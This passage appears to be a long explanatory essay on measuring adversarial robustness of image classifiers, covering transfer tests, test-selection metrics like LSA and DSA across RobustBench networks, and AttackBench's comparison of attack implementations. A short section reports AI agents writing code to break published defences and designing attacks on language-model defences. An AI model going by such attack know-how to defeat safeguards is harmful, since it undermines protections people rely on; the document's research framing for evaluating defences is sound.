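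This problem is more serious in the other half of the experiment, where Dunn and colleagues made the tests for an ordinary ResNet50. The robust networks scored 36% and 32% on pixel tests and 25% and 22% on the new ones. The same correction would shrink this gap from 10 or 11 points to about 5.

When the team switched the source of the tests from EfficientNet-B4 to a ResNet50, the same robust networks' accuracy fell by 20 and 21 points on the pixel tests but by only 2 on the new tests. Pixel tests apparently work much better on a network with the same architecture as the one they were made for. At least part of the original gap may therefore reflect how poorly pixel tests carry over between architectures, rather than what adversarial training repaired.

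The pixel tests made for the ResNet50 were also surprisingly hard for the two robust networks. Dunn and colleagues report that these networks withstand 35% and 31% of direct pixel attacks, almost exactly their scores on the tests borrowed from the ResNet50. Borrowed tests are normally weaker than direct attacks, so the starting images may have been difficult, or the permitted changes may have been larger. The networks' accuracy on the unaltered images would help to show which explanation is right.

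Failures can also carry over between models because networks trained on the same photographs learn to rely on the same irrelevant features. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that a robust ImageNet classifier relied on such features, such as a jet of water for both "fireboat" and "fountain", and that leading ordinary classifiers did too. It attributed this mainly to the design of the training set. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) found that generated images misclassified by one model were also misclassified by others with different architectures. These faults differ from sensitivity to tiny pixel changes, so Dunn and colleagues may well be right about their tests. But any method that makes visible changes might find these faults, and knowing that a failure carries over isn't enough to identify its cause.

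### Pairs of models that differ in one respect

A custom model would have made the transfer experiment much more informative. Dunn and colleagues could have trained an ordinary ResNet50 from a new random start, using the same data as one of the robust networks but no adversarial training. They could then have run both sets of tests on it. If the pixel tests left this network with 10% accuracy and the robust one with 56%, adversarial training would account for most of the difference. If they left it with 50%, the explanation would be that the tests transfer poorly to a separately trained network.

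Public collections of pretrained models rarely contain two models that differ in only one way. A researcher who wants to know whether extra data makes a model harder to fool therefore has to train two models that differ only in their training data.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for testing defences. Many defences add one component to improve robustness and another to repair its side effects. They advise removing the components meant to provide robustness and attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, the remaining components are probably breaking it, so its failure against the full defence is little evidence of robustness. Likewise, if a defence's strength is adjustable, turning it down should make the network vulnerable.

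Custom pairs have a statistical problem of their own. Training starts from random weights, so two runs with identical settings end with slightly different robust accuracies. If s is the standard deviation between runs and the researcher trains k networks of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{2/k}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.6 percentage points. With one network of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 0.85 points, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that the two kinds differ. With five of each, the standard error drops to 0.38, but the researcher has to adversarially train ten networks, and most groups have enough compute for that only if the networks are small.

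A public checkpoint can sometimes serve as one of the two networks being compared. MeanSparse, for example, differs from the network it modifies only in the added operation. This works for parts that can be added after training. To test the effect of different training data, the researcher still has to train both networks.

### Attackers and defences that public collections leave out

The limit of 8/255 on each colour value suits photographs, but other domains need other limits. Carlini and colleagues note that when each feature is either present or absent, it can make more sense to limit how many features an attacker changes than how much each one changes. In malware detection or language modelling, an attacker may also find it hard to work out which features the model uses, whereas in image research the attacker edits the pixels directly. A network trained to resist small pixel changes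 wasn't built for any of these conditions.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) gives an example of a closer match. It tests defences for AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages, where the attacker supplies content for the page. The defences clean up the image before the agent sees it. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, compressing the image as a JPEG kept accuracy at 40.0%, and adding random noise kept it at 39.6%.

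RobustBench's entry rules generally exclude both kinds of defence. But these defences need few resources and people may well deploy them, so they should be studied, which a researcher can't do using only the public collection. The same experiment also shows the danger, because accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise when the attacker knew about the defence and attacked through it. Both figures are imprecise (the interval around the first runs from 1.7% to 16.7%), but the drop is too large for chance to explain.

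Another advantage of a new model is that nobody has yet adjusted an attack to it. Researchers who develop an attack on a well-known checkpoint can keep trying variants until one works, and then can't easily tell how much of its success depends on that network. They get a cleaner test if they settle on the method first and then train a new network to test it on. If they go on to adjust the attack using that network, they need another one for the final measurement.

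Comparing a new attack with older ones also requires care, because the older attacks' default settings suit older defences. If a team tunes its own attack to the custom model but runs the older attacks at their defaults, its attack will look better than it is.

### Can a new defence earn trust?

The obvious objection to building a model is that new defences have often failed under competent attack. If a team's attack breaks a defended model the team built itself, the model may have been weak. If a test generator finds few faults in the model, the defence may be hiding them, as obfuscated gradients hide adversarial examples. In either case, the researchers learn little about the method they are testing.

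The objection matters less for planted faults. A planted counterexample is valid even if the rest of the network isn't robust, so a study can count how often a test exposes a castle classifier's reliance on the sky without showing that the classifier is well defended. The objection matters most when a study depends on the claim that its custom model is hard to fool. Such a study needs to include an adaptive evaluation, release the model's weights and test a public model alongside the new one.

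For the adaptive evaluation, Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist of many tests that don't depend on anyone else's results. An attack with many steps should do better than a single-step attack, and doubling the number of steps should make no further difference. Attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't, on each image as well as on average, and exceptions suggest that the defence is masking its gradients. Attacks should succeed more often as the permitted change gets larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image solid grey, so if the network still appears to do better than guessing, the attack is faulty.

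Carlini and colleagues also recommend making adversarial examples on a similar undefended network and trying them on the defended one. This can get around masked gradients, because the attacker doesn't need the defended network's gradients. Carlini and colleagues stress that the checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, since some useless defences could pass it and Mądry and colleagues' network, one of the most durable, doesn't meet every item.

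Releasing the code and the exact weights used in the paper lets other people continue the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues ask for a clear installation guide and a single command that classifies an image with the full defence. This can save a lot of work. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the defences of 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

A team can use a public robust model to check its attack. If AutoAttack leaves a downloaded network with 44% accuracy and the team's own attack leaves it with 60%, the team's attack is weak, and the team should distrust any high robustness it measures with that attack on its custom model. The team learns less if the two attacks agree on the public model, because an attack can work well there and still fail against some peculiarity of the new defence.

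These steps don't give a new model the same standing as one that has withstood years of attacks. The team still chooses and runs the first evaluation, and others may never do a second. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. Releasing a model lets outsiders test it, but for most new models that probably doesn't happen for a long time.

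### Using AI agents for the evaluation

If AI agents could attack new defences competently, researchers might no longer have to wait for a custom model to be tested. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability by giving agents the code of a defence against adversarial images and asking them to write a program that breaks it. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those from real research code.

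In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the benchmark. They found 211 varied defence papers with public code, but couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course, which are also defences from the literature, rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible. They counted a defence as broken if an agent reduced its accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

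The best agent in that version got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a standard form, and made 22 of them usable for a gradient attack. It completed a single-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the TensorFlow software library. Much of the difficulty came from the code around the defences. A team that builds a new model can write clean, current code, which makes the model more like the exercises and easier for an agent to test.

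The cost was low, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model that ran the agent. A failed attempt is stronger evidence that a defence is sound if the agent reliably finds real flaws. In the earlier example of a defence with an 80% chance of being badly flawed, one failure reduces that chance to 34% if the agent would expose the flaw 87% of the time, but only to 72% if it would do so 37% of the time.

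These are rough illustrations, because the published success rates include defences that may be robust. The best attack on record leaves Mądry and colleagues' network with just over half of its clean accuracy, so the network would narrowly count as unbroken. For the same reason, an agent's failure doesn't prove that a defence is robust, though a success is conclusive if the altered images respect the threat model. Running the agent and publishing the result either way takes few resources.

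Two 2026 papers on language models suggest that the agents are becoming more useful, though they don't directly update the image figures. *AutoDojo* adapted attacks to ten defences using few queries, and some of the defences still gave protection. In *Claudini*, AI agents designed new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without access to the earlier methods, so a custom defence unlike anything in the literature may still need a human attacker.

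## How the choice of target changes a test method's measured value

If a test method's measured value depends heavily on the target network, a result from any single target, public or custom, is weak evidence about the method. If the target hardly matters, researchers may as well use whichever network takes the least compute. Ghamizi and colleagues examined this by running the same methods on one undefended network and five robust ones, all from RobustBench.

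### The targets in thirty testing papers

Ghamizi and colleagues first checked which targets other researchers had used. They found 86 papers on machine-learning testing from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 30 from leading software-engineering venues. Six of these appeared before anyone had published a robust model. None of the other 24 used a strong robust target; 22 used only non-robust networks, and two used networks with weak defences.

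The survey shows how common the practice was, but not how many conclusions it invalidated. In 21 of the 30 papers, the researchers didn't try to improve a network's accuracy, robustness or generalisation. Most of these papers proposed ways of generating inputs and judged the inputs by how much they raised coverage. A robust target might have lowered their failure counts, but it couldn't have overturned a claim of improved robustness, because they made none.

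### Neuron coverage, surprise and uncertainty

Labelling test inputs takes human labour, so testers want to spend it on the inputs that a network probably gets wrong. A selection metric scores unlabelled inputs. Ghamizi and colleagues evaluated the metrics from six published testing methods without the rest of each method.

One of the oldest is neuron coverage. A neuron is a single unit inside the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. For a set of inputs T and a network with N neurons, neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one input pushes above a threshold t:

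$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\,\left|\{\,n : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t\,\}\right| .$$

The idea resembles code coverage in ordinary software, where testers measure how much of a program their tests execute.

Surprise adequacy compares a network's activations on an input with its activations on the training data. *MetaSel* (2025), a paper on test selection, describes the two main versions. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how probable the input's activations are, given the training data, and treats improbable ones as surprising. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses distances between activations to prioritize inputs near the boundary between two classes. In both versions, the network is supposed to be more likely to get surprising inputs wrong.

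DeepGini needs only the probabilities p that the network assigns to its K classes. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c(x)^2 .$$

A network that is certain of its answer scores 0. One that is split evenly between two classes scores 0.5.

### The same metrics on six networks

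Ghamizi and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and used AutoAttack to make an altered version of each one for each network. They also took 1,000 images with common corruptions such as changes in brightness. They divided each set at random into 40 groups of 25, then calculated each metric's value and the network's accuracy for every group. Finally, they compared the two with Spearman's rank correlation,

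$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(R_m, R_a)}{\sigma_{R_m}\,\sigma_{R_a}},$$

where R_m ranks the groups by the metric, R_a ranks them by accuracy, and σ is the standard deviation of each set of ranks. The result is +1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The tester labels the highest-scoring groups first, so those groups should have the lowest accuracy. A good metric therefore has a correlation close to −1 between score and accuracy. If the correlation is close to +1, the tester starts with the groups that the network handles best, which is worse than choosing at random. With 40 groups, a correlation beyond about ±0.31 occurs by chance roughly one time in twenty.

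The table shows the correlations on the images altered by AutoAttack. Each robust network is named after its paper's first author. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, and WideResNet-70-16 has 70 and is wider.

| Network | Architecture | Robust accuracy | Neuron coverage | LSA | DSA | DeepGini |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | – | – | – | – |
| Engstrom | ResNet-50 | 49.25% | +0.927 | +0.906 | −0.936 | +0.967 |
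| Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% | +0.794 | +0.184 | −0.954 | +0.348 |
| Gowal28 | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | +0.792 | +0.277 | −0.959 | +0.858 |
| Gowal70 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% | +0.823 | −0.878 | −0.953 | +0.526 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | +0.928 | −0.963 | −0.938 | +0.862 |

AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on every image, so all 40 groups had an accuracy of zero. The correlations are undefined for this network because the groups had no order to compare with a metric's ranking. A researcher with only this target could learn nothing about how well the metrics find failures under a strong attack.

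How much the choice of robust network matters depends on the metric. DSA stays between −0.936 and −0.959 on all five networks, so a study that used any one of them would have reached the same favourable conclusion. LSA ranges from +0.906 on Engstrom to −0.963 on Rebuffi, so a researcher would strongly recommend it after testing only on Rebuffi but warn testers against it after testing only on Engstrom. A reader who saw only the average of the five LSA figures, about −0.09, would think the metric useless on every network, when it is excellent on two and harmful on another.

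Testers could still use a strong positive correlation if they knew about it in advance, by starting with the lowest-scoring groups instead. But with LSA they would need to know which kind of network they had, and they could find that out only by labelling images, which is the work the metric is supposed to save.

The positive figures for DeepGini are puzzling, since uncertain answers should be wrong more often. One possible explanation is that a strong attack can leave a network confident in a wrong answer, so the uncertain images may be the ones on which the attack failed. Ghamizi and colleagues don't test this.

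The undefended network can be compared with the others on unaltered images because it makes some mistakes on them. LSA and DSA look almost equally good there, at −0.768 and −0.787, but on Engstrom they score +0.829 and −0.816. This is the clearest evidence that the target can change a conclusion. A tester using only the undefended network would conclude that the two metrics are equivalent, while one using only Engstrom would conclude that DSA works and LSA does the opposite of what testers want.

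### Robustness, architecture or settings?

Robustness may not be the cause of these differences, because the six networks also differ in size, architecture and training data. Under AutoAttack, LSA's results follow the architecture exactly. Its correlations are strongly negative for both larger WideResNets, near zero for both smaller robust ones, and strongly positive for the only ResNet-50. LSA used the activations in each network's second-to-last layer, whose size differs between architectures, so the cause may have little to do with adversarial training.

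The undefended network and Carmon make a closer comparison because they share an architecture. On unaltered images, LSA's correlation is −0.768 on the undefended network and −0.093 on Carmon. Carmon's training apparently made LSA stop working, but it included both adversarial examples and additional unlabelled images. Separating their effects would require a custom pair of networks differing in only one of these.

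A metric's settings also affect its measured correlation. Ghamizi and colleagues found that raising LSA's feature count from the default 100 to 300 changed its correlation from +0.914 to −0.838 on the same network, Rebuffi, and the same unaltered images. Lowering the threshold for neuron coverage from 0.5 to 0.25 changed that metric's correlation on Gowal28 under AutoAttack from +0.792 to −0.692. Some of the apparent effect of the target may therefore come from default settings that suit one network and not another.

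This doesn't explain the largest difference, though. With 300 features, LSA under AutoAttack still has a correlation of +0.878 on Engstrom and −0.967 on Rebuffi. They report DSA's stability at only one setting, so there is no equivalent check for it.

On corrupted images, most correlations were weak. Ghamizi and colleagues slightly overstate this when they conclude that none of the metrics is related to accuracy on such images. DSA on Rebuffi reached −0.395, a stronger correlation than chance would usually produce, although a table with so many correlations will contain a few like that by luck. DSA's excellent results under AutoAttack don't carry over to fog or brightness, even on the same networks.

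### Using the selected tests to repair a network

Developers usually want to fix the failures they find, so Ghamizi and colleagues fine-tuned each network, training it for another 40 epochs (passes through the training data). In the guided versions, they replaced half of the original training images with examples built from images that a metric had selected. In the adversarial version, they also attacked the selected images with ten steps of PGD and trained on the results.

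The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The unguided version used the ordinary training images without selection. The augmented version replaced half of them with copies with altered colours or geometry.

| Network | Before | Unguided | Augmented images | Guided by neuron coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 36.6% | 33.1% | 23.8% |
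| Engstrom | 49.3% | 54.2% | 54.1% | 47.2% |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 57.8% | 54.6% | 50.4% |
| Gowal28 | 63.4% | 62.2% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| Gowal70 | 66.1% | 64.8% | 52.0% | 63.8% |
| Rebuffi | 66.6% | 54.5% | 49.2% | 50.6% |

Repair guided by neuron coverage raised robust accuracy from 0 to 23.8% on the undefended network but lowered it from 66.6% to 50.6% on Rebuffi. Based on these before-and-after figures, the method would appear either to improve or to damage robustness in a paper that reported only one target, depending on which target it used.

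Adversarial fine-tuning without any selection took the undefended network to 36.6%, so selecting by neuron coverage made the repair 12.8 points worse. On Rebuffi, unguided fine-tuning alone accounted for 12.1 of the 16 points lost, and neuron coverage accounts for at most the other 3.9. Rebuffi's original training used additional data and averaged the weights over time, and 40 more epochs on the standard images may have undone some of the benefit.

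Neuron coverage did worse than unguided fine-tuning on all six networks, so a good control would have led to the same verdict even on the undefended target. The comparison with augmented images depends on the target. Neuron coverage did worse on the undefended network and on Engstrom and Carmon, but better on the other three, by almost 12 points on Gowal70.

Ghamizi and colleagues state that plain adversarial training always gave the best robustness, but their figures include two exceptions. DeepGini reached 66.2% on Gowal70, compared with 64.8% for plain adversarial training, and LSA reached 63.9% on Gowal28, compared with 62.2%. With 1,000 test images, both differences are too small to be strong evidence. A more serious problem is the lack of a control with randomly selected images, which would show whether the metric led to a poor selection or whether training on any selected subset lowers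 robustness.

A metric that helps find failures can still be a poor guide for repairing them. On the undefended network, LSA had a useful correlation of −0.768 on unaltered images, but repair guided by LSA reached only 7.0% robust accuracy, the worst result of any metric.

### What a robust target cannot fix

A weak evaluation can mislead even when the target is robust. Unguided fine-tuning appeared to raise Rebuffi's accuracy under PGD from 70.5% to 75.2%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 66.6% to 54.5%. The undefended network looked even better after the same fine-tuning, with 85.0% under PGD and 68.9% under FGSM. PGD should reduce accuracy more than FGSM does, so the 85.0% is suspect, and AutoAttack's 36.6% is more credible.

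Data leakage is another such flaw, and it made results more misleading on robust targets than on the undefended one. Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the repair guided by neuron coverage but tested the networks on the same images they had used to make the new training examples. This raised apparent robust accuracy by 3.5 points, to 27.3%, on the undefended network and by 30.4 points, to 87.4%, on Gowal28.

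Researchers can use a robust network to test whether a repair method damages robustness, but an undefended network has no robustness to lose. When Ghamizi and colleagues fine-tuned Carmon without adversarial examples or selection, its robust accuracy fell from 59.5% to 6.6%. With images selected by neuron coverage, it ended at 57.2%. The corresponding results on the undefended network were 2.2% and 1.4%. The 57.2% may mean only that the guided training changed Carmon less, since Carmon's accuracy on unaltered images was also about five points lower than after unguided training.

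### How far these results reach

For each hazard, Ghamizi and colleagues looked for at least one case in which avoiding it would change the conclusion. They found one for the choice of target, but their experiment can't show how often a published conclusion would change. They used one dataset and six networks, and the study is a preprint. They repeated the experiments five times and report a standard deviation below 1%, so large differences are unlikely to be noise from training.

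They also used reimplementations of neuron coverage and surprise adequacy from a separate software library, and had to adapt other code from TensorFlow to PyTorch, another machine-learning framework. They acknowledge that this may have caused slight differences. I am less sure about LSA than about DSA because LSA is sensitive to the number of features, while DSA's results barely change between networks.

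The experiment also did not evaluate complete test generators. AutoAttack produced the altered images, and the metrics only ranked them. The measured value of a generator that moves objects or redraws digits might depend much less on whether the target was trained against small pixel changes.

### Targets in recent test-generation studies

More recent studies mostly still use ordinary networks. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) tested their generator, LATTE, on ten networks that had all received what they call standard training. They chose accurate networks so that poor training wouldn't explain the failures. LATTE encodes an image as a compact description with a generative model, moves that description some way towards an image of another class, and decodes the result.

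Duan and colleagues' results show the problem with easy targets. They gave each method 100 starting images and a large budget, then counted how many images led to at least one failure. LATTE succeeded with 100% and its rival Mimicry with 98% or 99%, so this measure could hardly separate them. The researchers noticed this and relied more on the number and variety of failures. On one small digit classifier, for example, LATTE produced 2,982 failures and Mimicry 2,451. These results don't show whether LATTE would keep its lead on a robust network.

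In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) found the same ceiling effect when they compared three kinds of image generator on ordinary classifiers. With larger changes to the images, 97% to 100% of the starting images led to a misclassification with every generator. With smaller changes, the rates on handwritten digits differed clearly, at 4%, 8% and 51%.

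Human checks also separated the three generators. With the larger changes, they caused 99, 96 and 87 misclassifications of digits, but people judged only 36, 42 and 12 of these to be valid digits that kept their original label. The generators fooled the classifier about equally often, but the last produced about a third as many useful tests as either of the others. A robust target alone would not have revealed this, since it should also answer with the new digit when a change turns one digit into another.

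Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, also had people confirm that the images were valid. They tested a small network for digits and clothing and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, both reused from earlier work. They divided the number of confirmed failures by the number of starting images they had to try, and got rates between 2.2% and 26.8%. With a stricter definition of success, even ordinary targets left plenty of room to compare methods.

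Another way to avoid a ceiling is to weaken the attack. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) adjusts its attacks by hand so that accuracy on the altered images stays above 40% but is at least 30% lower than on normal ones. On one digit classifier, FGSM reduced accuracy from 96.56% to 58.17%. Accuracy in this range leaves enough right and wrong answers to compare selection methods. But the paper sets the difficulty separately for each network, so a difference between two networks may come from the attack settings.

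In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four generators on three ordinary networks and found that the results shifted considerably with dataset complexity. But they used a different network for each dataset (LeNet-5 for digits, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet), so their experiment can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the target.

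The broadest of these studies, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a related limitation. It evaluated 15 selection metrics, including neuron coverage, LSA, DSA and DeepGini, on 13 networks. It extended the tests to film reviews, Android apps and steering angles for cars, but lists no adversarially trained network. It found no clear change in the metrics' performance between different kinds of altered data. However, it used a single network for all the alterations of each kind of data, so this finding doesn't show whether the target matters.

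Their adversarial tests also show how an undefended network can make a task easier than it looks. LeNet-5 classified 98.68% of the original digit test set correctly, but only 50.06% of a test set that was half unaltered and half adversarial images. If its accuracy on the unaltered half matched its accuracy on the original set, it got only about 1.4% of the adversarial half right. A metric could then do well at finding mistakes just by recognising altered images. A robust network would still classify many altered images correctly, so the metric would have to distinguish the alterations that cause mistakes from those that don't.

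None of the five studies that name their networks lists an adversarially trained target. These studies are too few and too loosely chosen to measure current practice the way the survey of 30 papers did, but nothing in them suggests that practice has changed.

Some researchers have a principled reason for continuing to test on ordinary networks. Duan and colleagues argue that an attacker tries to succeed within explicit limits on how much the input changes, whereas a tester looks for varied failures and unstable decisions. Riccio and Tonella similarly think that generators that alter pixels are more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because cameras rarely produce such changes. On this view, a developer who plans to deploy an ordinary classifier should test one.

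I find this convincing when the aim is to find faults in a particular network, but less so when the aim is to show that one test generator is better than another, since that claim is supposed to hold for networks the researchers didn't test. Adding a robust checkpoint would be an easy way to check it, at least on CIFAR-10, where all four of these generator studies already have a working setup. If the generators ranked the same, the choice of target would matter less for this kind of testing than it did for LSA.

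## What a shared model does and does not make comparable

Suppose two teams test different attacks on the same RobustBench checkpoint, and one attack fools the network on 45% of the images while the other fools it on 48%. The gap can't come from a difference between networks, because both teams used the same file. But the second attack still may not be better. The teams may have used different images, allowed different changes to the images or used different amounts of computation, and any of these could produce a three-point gap.

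In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how much results on the same network vary when only the attack code changes. Some of the differences are far larger than three points.

### What the checkpoint fixes and what it leaves open

A checkpoint fixes the weights, and the code that loads it fixes the architecture and usually the scaling of the inputs. Together they determine the network's output for any image, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. If the network misclassifies an altered image in one laboratory, it should therefore misclassify it in another. If a team publishes its altered images without rounding their values, anyone can check them by running each one through the network once, without repeating the attack. Two teams can also pool their successful attacks image by image to tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. Other teams can't do either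 with a custom model that stays private.

Teams that share a model still choose their own test images. If each team draws its own 1,000 images at random, the standard error of the difference between their results is about 2.2 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. Teams also choose how much the attacker may change each pixel. The usual limit of 8/255 is about 0.0314, so a team that rounds it to 0.03 lowers the limit by about 4%.

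Even the reported quantity can differ. Some attacks search for the worst error within a fixed limit, and papers about them report the success rate at that limit. Others search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and papers about them often report the median size of that change. A median of 6/255 means that the attack succeeds on half of the images with changes of that size or less. It doesn't show how many more images the attack succeeds on at 8/255, so it can't be compared directly with a success rate at that limit.

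The amount of computation each attack uses also matters. PGD with 100 steps uses about 200 passes through the network, because each step takes a forward pass to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With 20 random restarts, it uses about 4,000. Matching the number of steps doesn't equalize computation, because some attacks need several passes per step or search for good settings as they run. A team that gives its own attack more passes may credit the algorithm with a gain that came from the extra computation.

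### How AttackBench compares attacks

Cinà and colleagues collected 20 attacks from six public software libraries and, where available, the inventors' code. They count an implementation once for each kind of limit it supports, for a total of 102: six for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. An ℓ0 limit caps how many values the attacker may change, and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes.

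The five CIFAR-10 targets are an undefended network from RobustBench and four defended ones. One defence has a provable guarantee, one combines adversarial training with adjusted confidence scores, one obscures its gradients, and one combines adversarial training with data augmentation. Cinà and colleagues knew that the gradient-obscuring defence was weak against attacks that use no gradients, and included it to see how gradient attacks perform when the gradients are misleading. The four ImageNet targets are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. All implementations ran on the same images, either the full CIFAR-10 test set or 5,000 images from ImageNet.

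Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit, and keeps the smallest successful change found during the run. Many implementations instead return the last image they tried, which may be worse than an earlier one. Cinà and colleagues credit Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues with identifying this problem in earlier work on why gradient attacks fail. Cinà and colleagues left the attacks' settings at their defaults, except for the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), whose usual 10,000 steps would exceed the limit.

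Attacks that work within a fixed limit need an extra procedure to find the smallest change that succeeds. AttackBench doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one limit that works and one that doesn't, it repeatedly tries the midpoint. It makes ten such trials within the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200.

From the smallest changes, Cinà and colleagues draw a curve for each attack and network. Its height ρₐ(ε) is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when attack a may make changes up to size ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy ρ and falls as ε grows. The area under the robustness curve is

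$$A_a(\varepsilon_0) = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

and a stronger attack has a smaller area. To see how small the area could be, they build a composite "best attack" a\*, which takes for each image the smallest successful change that any tested attack found. The upper end of the integral, ε₀, is the smallest limit at which this composite fools the network on every image.

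An attack that never succeeded would leave the curve flat, with an area of ρ × ε₀. Local optimality is the attack's improvement on that rectangle, as a fraction of the best attack's improvement:

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a(\varepsilon_0)}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{a^*}(\varepsilon_0)} .$$

It is 1 for an attack that always finds the smallest known change and 0 for one that never succeeds. If clean accuracy is 90% and ε₀ is 10, the rectangle has an area of 9. If the best attack's area is 4 and the tested attack's area is 5, local optimality is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 0.8. Global optimality is the average over M networks, so that an attack can't win by suiting just one of them:

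$$\bar{\xi}_a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \xi_{a,m} .$$

With 0.8 on one network and 0.4 on a second, it is 0.6.

These scores solve the problem of mixed measures, since they cover all sizes of change at once. But they depend on which attacks have been tested so far. If a new attack lowered the best area in the example from 4 to 3, the old attack's local optimality would drop from 0.8 to 0.67, even though the attack itself hadn't changed. AttackBench recalculates all scores from stored results when a new attack arrives, so readers shouldn't compare scores from different dates.

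### The same attack from two libraries

APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, is the clearest example of how much the code matters. Cinà and colleagues ran its inventors' code and the version in ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) on the same five CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows optimality in percent.

| Target | ℓ1, original | ℓ1, ART | ℓ2, original | ℓ2, ART | ℓ∞, original | ℓ∞, ART |
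|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 96 | 12 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 93.2 |
| Provable guarantee | 83 | 33 | 81.1 | 59.0 | 97.8 | 62.0 |
| Adjusted confidence | 89 | 42 | 96.6 | 95.7 | 99.0 | 92.6 |
| Obscured gradients | 91 | 37 | 92.8 | 52.8 | 93.2 | 76.0 |
| Adversarial training with augmentation | 97 | 3 | 96.0 | 54.3 | 98.4 | 63.5 |
| Average | 90.9 | 25.6 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 97.5 | 77.5 |

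Under the ℓ1 limit, switching from the original implementation to the ART library's version lowers the attack's average score from 90.9% to about 26%, and its score on the last network from 97% to 3%. A new attack that averaged 60% under this limit would appear much stronger than ART's version and much weaker than the original, even though both comparisons would use the same public networks.

The choice of target also affects whether anyone notices such a problem. A developer who checked ART's ℓ2 version on the undefended network would find it only two points behind the original, but it is 42 points behind on the adversarially trained network.

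Cinà and colleagues trace the poor ART scores to the default number of random starting points, five in ART and one in the original. A trial of 100 steps takes about 200 passes with one start but about 1,000 with five, so the budget would run out after roughly two of the ten trials, before the search reached small changes. The low score is therefore partly due to the benchmark. A researcher who tests at one fixed limit on the size of the change doesn't run this search, so with plenty of computing, extra starting points should make the attack stronger.

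The number of starts alone doesn't explain why the gap on the undefended network is 2 points under ℓ2 and 84 under ℓ1. Cutting the search short may leave the attack near the limit where it began, which may work better for some networks and limits than others. The gap may also arise because the inventors' ℓ1 code uses a version of APGD redesigned to replace the ordinary kind of step, which works badly under this limit. Running ART's code with a single start would help separate these explanations.

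### Losses, batches and programming errors

On ImageNet, the original APGD scores almost 60 points lower than the version in another library, AdvLib. The scores are 39.1% and 97.0% under ℓ∞, and 36.2% and 95.9% under ℓ2. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio by default.

If that is the cause, its effect depends heavily on the target. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the same two versions average 97.5% and 96.2% under ℓ∞. A researcher who compared them only on those networks would reasonably have treated them as interchangeable. Running the original code on ImageNet with the other loss would test the explanation directly.

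Other differences change how much computation an attack needs without changing the idea behind it. Some versions of CW and FAB (the attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest change) compute the gradients of two class scores separately, although a single backward pass could give the gradient of their difference. When the number of passes is limited, this leaves fewer steps for the attack.

Even batch size can change an attack's measured success rate. With batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, the TorchAttacks library's version of APGD had a 5.2% success rate on the undefended network under ℓ∞. The network misclassifies that share of images without any attack, so APGD had apparently achieved nothing. When Cinà and colleagues processed images one at a time, the same version succeeded on every image and was among the best implementations.

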